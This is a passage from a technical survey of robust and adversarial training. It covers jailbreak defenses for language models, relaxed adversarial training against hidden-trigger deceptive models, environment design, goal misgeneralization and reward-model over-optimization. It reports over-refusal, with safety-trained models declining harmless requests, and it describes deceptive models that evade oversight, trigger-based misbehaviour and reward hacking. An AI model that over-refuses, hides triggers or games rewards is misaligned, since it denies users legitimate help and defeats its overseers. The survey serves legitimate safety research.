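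Distributional adversarial training (DAT) is motivated by the argument that earlier methods search thoroughly around each training prompt but start from too few prompts. A model may therefore refuse a request but answer it in another language or in the past tense. DAT uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere, to generate prompts that would plausibly lead to a given harmful answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, the researchers generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best against the model, and ran continuous adversarial training (CAT) around those.

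The table shows the share of 100 other harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B. MixAT combines CAT with attacks on the text itself.

| Training | Optimized text | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| LAT | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
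| Generated prompts without CAT | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

CAT and LAT protected the model against several attacks that were absent from their training, but not against generated prompts. Training on generated prompts alone left the model vulnerable to random variations. DAT did best overall, but the model had been trained on prompts from the same kind of generator, so its 32% does not measure robustness to an unfamiliar attack. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) provide a better test in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*. They used a second language model to rewrite requests and attack the released DAT version of another model, Qwen2.5-14B. Their implementation succeeded on 35% of requests, while the original evaluation had reported 0% for the same type of attack.

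Hu and colleagues also prove that if the robust loss never exceeds $M$ in absolute value, and the generator's distribution of prompts for a given answer is on average within a total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the real one, then the average robust losses under the two distributions differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$. For $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the difference is at most 0.1. However, nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing the real distribution, and keeping only the 16 most effective prompts changes the generator's distribution. The bound also concerns an average, so the generator can miss a prompt that one user in a million sends, and $\varepsilon$ will barely change.

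Defenses can transfer poorly between attacks in models that rank search results or score chatbot answers, as well as in chatbots. Failure is easy to define for these scoring models, for example when an altered bad answer outscores a good one. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that training against one kind of alteration often gave little protection against others. Training against several kinds together could protect better than training against one, even against that one kind.

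### Tolerating a small chance of failure

Developers can also accept some risk and use tests to estimate it, much as the scenario approach samples constraints. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, gives a simple calculation. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in $n$ independent tests and will face $m$ inputs from the same distribution. If every failure rate was equally plausible before testing, the chance of at least one failure is

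$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

After a million clean tests, the risk of failure is about 1% over 10,000 uses and 50% over a million uses. If serious harm requires two separate failures, a 1% risk falls to roughly 0.01%.

The calculation fails if the tests differ from real use in a way that affects the model's behaviour. For example, a model might behave badly only when the date is 2030 or later. No number of tests with earlier dates would reveal this.

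### Relaxed adversarial training

Hubinger developed relaxed adversarial training for such cases, building on a proposal by Paul Christiano. Christiano separates acceptable behaviour from good performance. Making an honest mistake or doing nothing is acceptable. The standard for acceptable behaviour should be strict enough that developers would be satisfied with a model that always meets it and does well on average, but easy enough to meet that requiring it does not make training much harder.

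An ordinary adversary has to produce a concrete input on which the model behaves unacceptably, which may be impossible. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody had factored when Hubinger wrote. A model could behave badly only when its input contains the two factors. The model can check them with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce such an input. A relaxed adversary only has to describe the input, for example as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", and Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input.

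In the simplest version, the model incurs a penalty if an overseer judges that it would behave unacceptably in the situation described. The adversary must then avoid descriptions such as "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", which no model could pass. Hubinger's main version instead weights each situation by its probability:

$$L_M=P_M\big(\alpha(x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy}\big)\cdot P_M\big(C(M,x)\mid\alpha(x),\,x\sim\text{deploy}\big).$$

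- $M$ is the model, and $x\sim\text{deploy}$ is an input drawn from those it will meet in use.
- $\alpha$ is the adversary's description, which is true or false of each input.
- $C(M,x)$ means that $M$ behaves unacceptably on $x$.
- $P_M$ is a probability estimated by the overseer, typically a person who can consult $M$ itself.

The penalty is the estimated chance that a situation arises multiplied by the chance of unacceptable behaviour if it does. A situation that arises in 20% of uses and leads to failure half the time gives a penalty of 0.1. A trigger that appears once in a million uses and always causes failure gives a penalty of only 0.000001. Like any average, the penalty therefore gives little weight to a rare catastrophe. Hubinger suggests weighting failures by their severity, which would help if the overseer can estimate it.

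The product is the probability that the description applies and the model fails, so it cannot exceed the overall probability of failure. The description "any input" reaches that maximum. With consistent estimates, the adversary adds nothing to the largest possible penalty, and the min-max problem reduces to minimizing the overall probability of failure. Hubinger notes that the overseer could estimate this probability directly. He keeps the adversary because, in practice, a specific description is easier to check and developers can train a separate adversary to find better descriptions. The proposal comes from work on adversarial training and AI oversight, and shares only the min-max form with robust optimization.

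### Does it need transparency tools?

Hubinger concludes that the method depends on transparency tools, which show how a model arrives at its outputs. Part of his argument is hard to dispute. Suppose two models behave identically on every input anyone can produce before deployment, but one fails when given the factors of RSA-2048. No behavioural test before deployment can distinguish them, so the overseer needs evidence from the weights or the training process.

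The overseer also has to remain uncertain about a model until there is good evidence that it is safe, because otherwise an opaque bad model could pass. Opaque good models then fail too, so the method can succeed only if training can find a capable model that the overseer can verify is acceptable. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition.

Not every guarantee requires transparency. If failures are random and the tests match real use, enough tests without a failure can show that the risk is small without anyone looking inside the model. Evidence from the weights also does not have to be understandable to people. IBP uses the weights to prove facts about a network even if nobody understands it. But it needs precise definitions of the permitted inputs and the bad outputs, and "any situation after 2030" and "unacceptable" are too vague.

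The argument also leaves open whether good enough tools exist. Training on the overseer's estimate may itself teach a model only to look acceptable. Hubinger answers that oversight only has to prevent deceptive models from arising, not detect a model that is already skilled at deception. An earlier, trusted version of the model can help check each new version if the checks are frequent enough. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes relaxed adversarial training in five of the 11. These five proposals train directly on the overseer's estimate because Hubinger thinks checks after training are unlikely to catch a model that is trying to deceive them.

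### WARDEN

WARDEN, introduced by Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, takes its objective directly from DRO. It keeps the existing search for harmful embeddings and changes only how training combines the resulting losses. CAT averages them, while WARDEN minimizes the worst average over a Kullback-Leibler ball. It applies the usual dual for such a ball to each batch, so the most successful attacks count most, and adds a constant to the temperature $\lambda$ to keep it above zero. WARDEN can learn $\lambda$ gradually or recompute it at every step by solving a one-variable convex problem. The researchers report that training takes about as much computation in total as the original methods.

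The table shows results with $\lambda$ recomputed at each step. Attack success is averaged over four types of attack on 40 harmful requests. The last two columns show the share of 40 simple harmless requests that the model answered. CAPO is a variant of CAT that trains on preferences between answers and uses no separate set of harmless requests.

| Model and base method | Attack success, base | Attack success, WARDEN | Harmless answered, base | Harmless answered, WARDEN |
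|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |

The gains were largest where the base method left the most failures. The Zephyr model became safer partly by refusing more than half of the harmless requests. Learning $\lambda$ gradually had a similar effect on Llama-3-8B with CAT, where no attack succeeded but the model answered only 65% of harmless requests.

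Some of the smaller gains may be noise. The publicly released CAT version of Llama-3-8B had an attack success rate of 1.3%, compared with 6.3% for the researchers' retrained copy. This difference between two versions of the same baseline is larger than WARDEN's improvement on the retrained copy. The radius also affects the results. For Mistral with CAPO, a radius of about 0.1 worked best, and larger values made the model less robust.

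The ball contains only attacks that the search has found, so reweighting cannot introduce a new type of attack. CAT trains on perturbed embeddings and the tests included text attacks, so there is some evidence of transfer. But the tests did not include the generated prompts that defeated CAT in the earlier comparison. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

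### Adversarial Self-Distillation

DAT and WARDEN change which attacks training emphasizes, while Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) changes what the model learns from them. Adversarial training usually teaches a model to produce a refusal from the first word. If an attack gets it to begin a harmful answer, it may have learned nothing about how to stop. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore train the model on its own harmful answers:

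1. Attack the current model and collect the altered requests that succeed.
2. Let the model, as the student, answer an altered request.
3. Give the original request to a frozen copy, the teacher, which would normally refuse it. At each token of the student's answer, compute the teacher's probabilities for the next token.
4. If a judge finds the answer harmful, move the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token.

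The same update on ordinary requests, called the benign anchor, limits unwanted changes.

Suppose the student has already written a partial answer $w$, and let $K(w)$ be the expected total Kullback-Leibler divergence between student and teacher over the rest of the answer. Their probabilities of refusing in the rest of the answer then differ by at most $\sqrt{K(w)/2}$. For example, if the teacher would refuse 95% of the time and $K(w)=0.02$, the student refuses at least 85% of the time. This bound is useful only if the teacher is safe. The loss used in training also only approximates $K(w)$.

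The researchers tested 100 harmful requests that were not used in training. They also measured over-refusal with 250 safe requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Training | Harmful requests on which any attack succeeded | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | No adversarial training | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ASD | 14% | 31.2% |
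| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT, then ASD | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | No adversarial training | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | LAT | 96% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | ASD | 8% | 44.0% |

ASD's training included nearly every type of attack in the test, including rewriting by a language model, which caused most of DAT's failures. ASD's advantage over DAT is therefore not evidence of better transfer. In a test closer to an unfamiliar attack, the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. With eight tokens supplied, the DAT model on Qwen no longer refused explicitly, while the ASD model still did in a substantial share of cases. On Llama, both models complied 9% of the time, and DAT refused explicitly more often than ASD.

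Over-refusal was severe on Qwen. The ASD model refused 68% of safe requests that used a word with a second, harmful meaning, compared with 8% before training. For example, it called ending a computer process inappropriate, then gave the commands anyway. The benign anchor prevents even worse over-refusal. In an experiment on Llama, one round of training without the anchor produced a model that answered none of the 250 safe requests, whereas the model trained with it answered 75.6%. Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed in either case, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the over-refusal.

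ASD also requires a lot of computation, with about 228,000 attack attempts in each round. The reported models took five rounds for Qwen and seven for Llama. The researchers chose the Llama round with the best test result, in which attacks broke 8% of the test requests. That share was 14% after nine rounds and 16% after ten. ASD cites the min-max objective of adversarial training but does not use the theory of robust optimization, and its set contains only attacks that the search can find. After nine rounds, only two of the roughly 228,000 attempts on the training requests succeeded against Llama, yet attacks still broke 14 of the 100 test requests. Part of this gap exists because the test was more thorough, sampling 1,000 answers to each unmodified request instead of 256.

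## Minimax regret and adversarial environment design

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward, an adversary can design the whole task, whereas attacks on a language model change one prompt at a time. The developer leaves some features of the environment open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a second program chooses them during training. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this approach unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Each complete choice of features is called a level, and the aim is to train an agent that can cope with levels it has never seen.

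### Unsolvable levels

The most direct adversary picks the levels that minimize the agent's return, which is its total reward. In a maze, it can wall off the goal, so the agent gets a return of zero whatever it does and has nothing to learn. Dennis and colleagues saw the same effect with a simulated hopping robot whose joints the adversary could push. They raised the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the adversary kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training.

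Judging levels by regret removes this incentive. Let $U_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected return on level $\theta$ of a policy $\pi$, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Then

$$\mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}U_\theta(\pi')-U_\theta(\pi).$$

If the goal is walled off, the best policy also gets zero, so the regret is zero. The adversary gains only from levels that some policy could handle better. It chooses a distribution $\Lambda$ of levels, and the game is

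$$\min_\pi\ \max_\Lambda\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[\mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi)\big].$$

At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, the agent's largest regret is as small as possible.

Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the differences within either class. Dennis and colleagues proved that if some policy succeeds on every solvable level, then so does every minimax regret policy. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level always has regret below the gap, while a policy that fails on a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap there.

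Neither the worst return nor the average return has this property. If one policy returns 0 on both of two levels and another returns 100 and $-1$, the worst-case rule picks the policy that never succeeds. Suppose instead that there are five levels. A steady policy returns 75 on every level, while five others each return 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each policy. Training on random levels favours those five because they average 80, although each fails on one level. Their largest regret is 100, compared with 25 for the steady policy, so minimax regret selects the steady one. This holds only if the agent cannot choose between policies at random. An agent that picks one of the five at random has an expected return of 80 on every level and a largest regret of only 20, even though it fails a fifth of the time.

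### Unequal noise in supervised learning

As in the dose example, noise can distract a worst-case learner much as an unsolvable maze does. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) makes the general case for using regret instead of loss in such situations.

In one example, a learner must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as a single estimate of the means of two distributions, and the loss is squared error. The first distribution always gives 0.1. The second gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5 and every estimate has an expected loss of at least 0.25.

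| Estimate | Loss on the first distribution | Loss on the second | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO picks 0.6, which lowers the loss by 0.03 on the noisy distribution but raises it by 0.21 on the other. Minimax regret picks 0.3, which is closer to the two means overall.

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example that favours DRO. Suppose three models have losses of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.51, 0.4) on two distributions. The lowest attainable losses are 0 and 0.4, so the models' largest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51. Minimax regret therefore selects the second model, although its loss is only 0.01 lower than the third model's on the first distribution and 0.5 higher on the second. This happens because no reasonable compromise can match the first model's loss on the first distribution, which may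 be the result of overfitting.

When their method learns from $n$ examples and no test distribution multiplies the weight of any example by more than $B$, the learned model's largest regret exceeds the smallest attainable by an amount of order $B/\sqrt n$. For squared loss and a convex set of models, this excess falls to order $B/n$. The computation grows with the square of $n$, and Agarwal and Zhang left open whether other methods could scale better. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) reports progress on that question.

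### PAIRED, level replay and ACCEL

Computing regret requires the best attainable return on each level, which developers usually don't know. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues proposed, uses a second agent as the benchmark. Training repeats four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level.
2. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each try it several times.
3. The antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return serves as the estimate of regret.
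4. Reinforcement learning updates the adversary and the antagonist to increase this difference, and the protagonist to reduce it.

Faster solutions earn more reward, so the adversary gains most from the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. The levels therefore tend to get harder as the protagonist improves. After training, protagonists succeeded in 40% of attempts at a hand-designed labyrinth and 18% of attempts at a hand-designed maze. Agents trained against a return-minimizing adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels solved neither.

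The equilibrium guarantee holds only if the adversary and the antagonist jointly choose the best response to the protagonist. Suppose the protagonist and the antagonist never move and the adversary always walls off the goal. No player can gain by changing its behaviour alone, so this is also an equilibrium, even though the protagonist has learned nothing.

Training a level designer is also a hard learning problem, because the designer places many blocks before it gets any feedback. Prioritized level replay avoids training a designer by searching random levels instead. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) presents a robust version that keeps a buffer of the levels with the highest estimated regret so far. In each episode, the method either trains the agent on a level from the buffer or tests the agent on a new random level, which enters the buffer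 if its estimated regret is high enough.

The robust version does not train on the random levels, because doing so would teach the agent to do well on typical levels at the expense of the worst ones. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share $p$ of the training uses the buffer, the agent's largest regret at equilibrium is guaranteed to be within $2(1-p)$ of the minimum. When half the training uses random levels, this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1.

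In a car-racing simulation, the robust version did better than the original on 20 copies of Formula One tracks, despite training on half as much data. PAIRED did badly there. Its adversary found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist drove poorly even on simple ones. Jiang and colleagues caution that their theory covers only the equilibrium and does not show that training will reach it.

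Random search becomes inefficient when few levels are useful. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore added editing, in a method called ACCEL that can start from levels as simple as an empty room. After training on a level from the buffer, ACCEL makes a few small changes, such as adding or removing blocks, tests the agent on the edited level, and keeps that level if the estimated regret is high. This works well if small edits usually change the regret only slightly. On mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than those in training, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time and those from level replay 25%, while every other method failed.

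### Estimating regret

Level replay and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the agent's own records. One common estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\big(R_{\max}-\hat V(s_t)\big),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $R_{\max}$ is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level, and $\hat V(s_t)$ is the return it predicts from its situation at step $t$. Another, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which the agent did better than it predicted and counts worse results as zero.

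Maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss can both miss the levels with the highest regret. Suppose solving a maze returns 1 and the agent's predictions are accurate. If the agent solves a maze half the time, $R_{\max}$ is 1 and the prediction is about 0.5, so maximum Monte Carlo correctly estimates the regret at about 0.5. If a maze is solvable but the agent has never solved it, $R_{\max}$ and the prediction are both 0, so the estimate is 0 although the true regret is 1. Positive value loss is also 0, because the return has never exceeded the prediction. The designer then does not select the maze, just as if it were unsolvable.

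Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, tested these estimates in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal. Only a small share of random mazes require the agent to fetch the key, and level replay did extremely poorly with either estimate. Their alternative, Maximised Negative Advantage, looks for opportunities that the agent missed. If the level involves no randomness and the predictions $V$ are accurate, then

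$$\mathrm{Regret}\ \ge\ \max_k\Big[\sum_{j<k}\gamma^jr_j+\gamma^kV(s_k)\Big]-V(s_0),$$

where $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$ and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The bound holds because another policy could repeat the agent's first $k$ actions and then continue as the agent usually does. For example, suppose the agent predicts a return of 0.3 at the start and 0.8 once it has the key, with no reward in between. Ignoring discounting, its regret is at least 0.5. The practical estimate applies this idea from every step and compares the best prediction with what followed, so it is high when the agent reaches a promising position and then wastes it.

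Predictions that are too high could give an unsolvable level a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This again excludes some solvable levels. With the new estimate, level replay became the best of the earlier methods on the key mazes. A trained designer that builds each maze as the agent explores it did even better because it gets feedback on each part. Its advantage was larger on training mazes of 17 by 17 and 21 by 21 squares than on the usual 13 by 13, but training took about four times as long.

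*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) combines positive value loss with the error of a learned model that predicts what will happen next. It also favours levels that seem to help the agent on other levels. With the same number of updates, its agents' success rate on test mazes was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, with 6% more training time. However, prediction error is an indirect sign of regret, since random events can keep it high on a level the agent has mastered. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) rewards the designer when the agent improves on a fixed set of evaluation levels, with a penalty for uneven improvement. This measures learning directly, without estimating regret, but gives up the minimax regret guarantee.

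### When regret cannot fall

Training on minimax regret can stall even when regret is computed exactly. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, consider T-shaped mazes in which the agent cannot see whether the goal is at the left or the right end. The right choice earns 1 and the wrong one $-1$. The best policy for each maze earns 1, while guessing earns 0 on average, so guessing has a regret of 1, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where the return, and therefore the regret, is at most 0.9. An agent that fails every ordinary maze can thus still satisfy the minimax regret objective. The adversary keeps choosing T-mazes, and the agent stops improving on the ordinary ones.

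Subtracting the best attainable return cancels any difficulty that affects every policy. But in the T-mazes, the benchmark policy benefits from information the agent lacks, so the agent can't eliminate all of its regret.

Beukman and colleagues refine the objective by solving a series of games. After the first game, they fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary chose. They then remove those levels, let the adversary choose among the rest, and repeat until none are left. They prove that each new game leaves the regret on earlier levels unchanged and never raises the largest regret on the remaining ones, so the final policy keeps the original guarantee. It may not have the lowest possible regret on the later levels, because the fixed behaviour also applies wherever those levels look the same as earlier ones.

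The ReMiDi algorithm approximates this with several buffers of levels. In one test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, for a reward of 1 if right and $-1$ if wrong. The adversary could show or hide the answer, and hiding it multiplied the rewards by 10. Guessing when the answer is hidden has a regret of about 19.7, while the regret with a visible answer is at most 2, so level replay trained almost entirely on levels with hidden answers. Agents from both methods guessed right about 1 time in 64 when the answer was hidden. When it was visible, ReMiDi's agents always pulled the correct lever, but level replay's agents had never learned to use the answer. In similar tests with four simulated walking robots, ReMiDi scored between 193 and 344, and level replay between $-50$ and 126.

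Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to have high irreducible regret, and they note that such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that rough estimates of regret partly hide the problem, so it may become more serious as the estimates improve. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations can arise on which levels, which may be impractical outside simple simulations.

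### Learning the wrong goal

An agent can be skilled on unfamiliar levels and still pursue the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization. For example, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner may learn to go to that corner, even when the cheese is elsewhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied whether regret-based training can prevent this failure.

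The analysis compares the true goal with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. On most training levels, every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. On a revealing level, some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best true return. Revealing levels make up a small share $\alpha$ of the training distribution and a larger share $\beta$ of the levels where the policy is used. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $U_{\text{train}}$ and $U_{\text{use}}$ are the average true returns on the two distributions.

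The theorem about ordinary training concerns policies whose average return in training is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal in use and satisfies

$$U_{\text{use}}(\pi)<\max_{\pi'}U_{\text{use}}(\pi')-\beta C.$$

The proof uses an agent that always pursues the proxy goal. Its shortfall is zero on most training levels and at most 1 on the revealing ones, so its average shortfall in training is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=\varepsilon=0.01$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.8$, the shortfall can rise from at most 0.01 in training to more than 0.72 in use. The theorem shows that ordinary training permits such a policy, but doesn't show that training will find one.

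The theorem about minimax regret covers every policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. All such policies satisfy

$$U_{\text{use}}(\pi)\ge\max_{\pi'}U_{\text{use}}(\pi')-\varepsilon,$$

however rare the revealing levels are in the training distribution. The agent is assumed to see the whole level, so some policy is optimal on all of them and the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound has to allow for irreducible regret, as in the T-mazes. It also loosens in proportion if the adversary finds levels that are not quite the worst.

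This is a much stronger requirement than a nearly optimal average return, since it already rules out a serious failure on any level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether training can meet it in three grid worlds. They varied the share of revealing levels from 0.001% to 10% and measured the true return on revealing levels after training.

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Revealing levels | Share needed by ordinary training |
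|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

Ordinary training with too few revealing levels produced agents that competently pursued the proxy goal. In the third environment, for example, they collected more keys than they could use.

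Regret-based training generally worked with fewer revealing levels than ordinary training, because the adversary chose them more often than they occurred in the training distribution. In the first world, level replay and ACCEL both succeeded when 1% of levels were revealing, while ordinary training failed. The researchers also replaced the estimate of the best attainable return with the exact value, which they could compute for these small worlds. ACCEL then succeeded in all three worlds at every positive share of revealing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

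Exact values are not available in most applications. The usual estimate of regret is based on the highest return the agent has achieved so far on the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the world of keys and chests. Agents there seldom achieve a high return by chance on revealing levels, which have few chests, so the estimate understates the regret on those levels. ACCEL also did worse than level replay with the same estimate, apparently because editing levels let it move further in the wrong direction.

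The adversary must also be able to produce revealing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one, so ACCEL had to find at least one at random. When the edits could make this change, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even with no revealing levels in the training distribution. An adversary that minimizes return would not be a reliable substitute for one that maximizes regret, because it may select levels with a low attainable return over revealing ones.

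The most demanding assumption is that the true reward is available on the revealing levels, where the cheese is not in the corner. Developers do not need to know the proxy goal in advance, but the training reward must favour reaching the cheese over reaching the corner on these levels. If it mistakenly rewards reaching the corner, an agent that goes there has no measured regret, so choosing that level does not help the adversary maximize regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be misspecified in such rare cases. Their result therefore applies when the developer has specified the right goal but the agent has learned another, not when the specified goal is wrong.

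## Robust optimization of a learned reward

Nobody can write down a reward that captures everything people want from an answer, so developers of language models usually learn one from people's judgements. This learned reward is a proxy, and training can exploit its mistakes. Robust optimization can treat the reward itself as the uncertain quantity.

### Over-optimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has three steps:

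1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model $\hat r$ to these choices. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. A difference of 2 in reward implies a preference of 88%.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy $\pi$, the language model's probabilities for each answer, to maximize $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)]-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The second term penalizes Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference policy, usually the initial model.

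*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it in a synthetic setting, where a "gold" reward model took the place of human judges. As the policy moved away from the initial model, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gold reward under reinforcement learning follows

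$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value at $e$ times that distance, when the divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

The same curve fits direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit.

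The divergence penalty in step 3 mainly limits how far the policy moves; it does not correct the proxy. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably increase the gold reward. Quantilizers, a decision rule proposed for advanced AI, similarly limit departures from trusted behaviour.

Even a reward model that is right on average will overrate the answers that the policy learns to give, because maximizing $\hat r$ favours answers with positive errors. Suppose 100 answers are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring answer is then overrated by about 2.5 on average. A robust version replaces the single reward with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of plausible ones:

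$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)].$$

### Ensembles of reward models

The simplest set contains several reward models trained separately. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine their scores for an answer: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The minimum is at least as conservative as the objective above, because the adversary can pick a different model for each answer. It prevents over-optimization as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. The mean lacks this protection because one badly inflated score can raise it.

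Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They let an adversary change the probabilities of the different scores, at a cost of $\beta$ per unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence. The resulting reward is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This is the exponential reweighting used for Kullback-Leibler balls, with a fixed temperature $\beta$ and rewards in place of losses. A very high temperature gives the mean and a very low one gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

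Suppose eight reward models score an answer 4 and two score it 0. The mean is 3.2, the minimum is 0 and the variance is 2.56.

| Temperature $\beta$ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.06 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −1.92 |

At the lowest temperature, the variance penalty gives a reward below every model's score, which no reweighting of the ten scores could produce. Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's temperature equal to the coefficient of the policy's divergence penalty, but concede that the two have different roles and need not match. They also show that a Bayesian derivation leads to the same formula with both signs reversed. At a temperature of 1, this reversed formula raises the reward to 3.78. The case for pessimism is therefore that training pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates, not just that the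 reward is uncertain.

Tests on real preferences are less encouraging than the guarantee for the minimum score. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used comparisons labelled by people and found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent. Reward models trained on similar data can all overrate the same answers, and then even the lowest score is too high. Hahami and colleagues add that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members' errors are correlated, because it discards all the scores except the lowest.

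### Balls around preference data

The comparisons that define the reward can also be uncertain. DPO trains the policy on them directly, treating $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ as the reward of answer $y$. The margin $m$ is the preferred answer's implied reward minus the other's, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies DRO to this loss, using a ball of distributions around the recorded comparisons.

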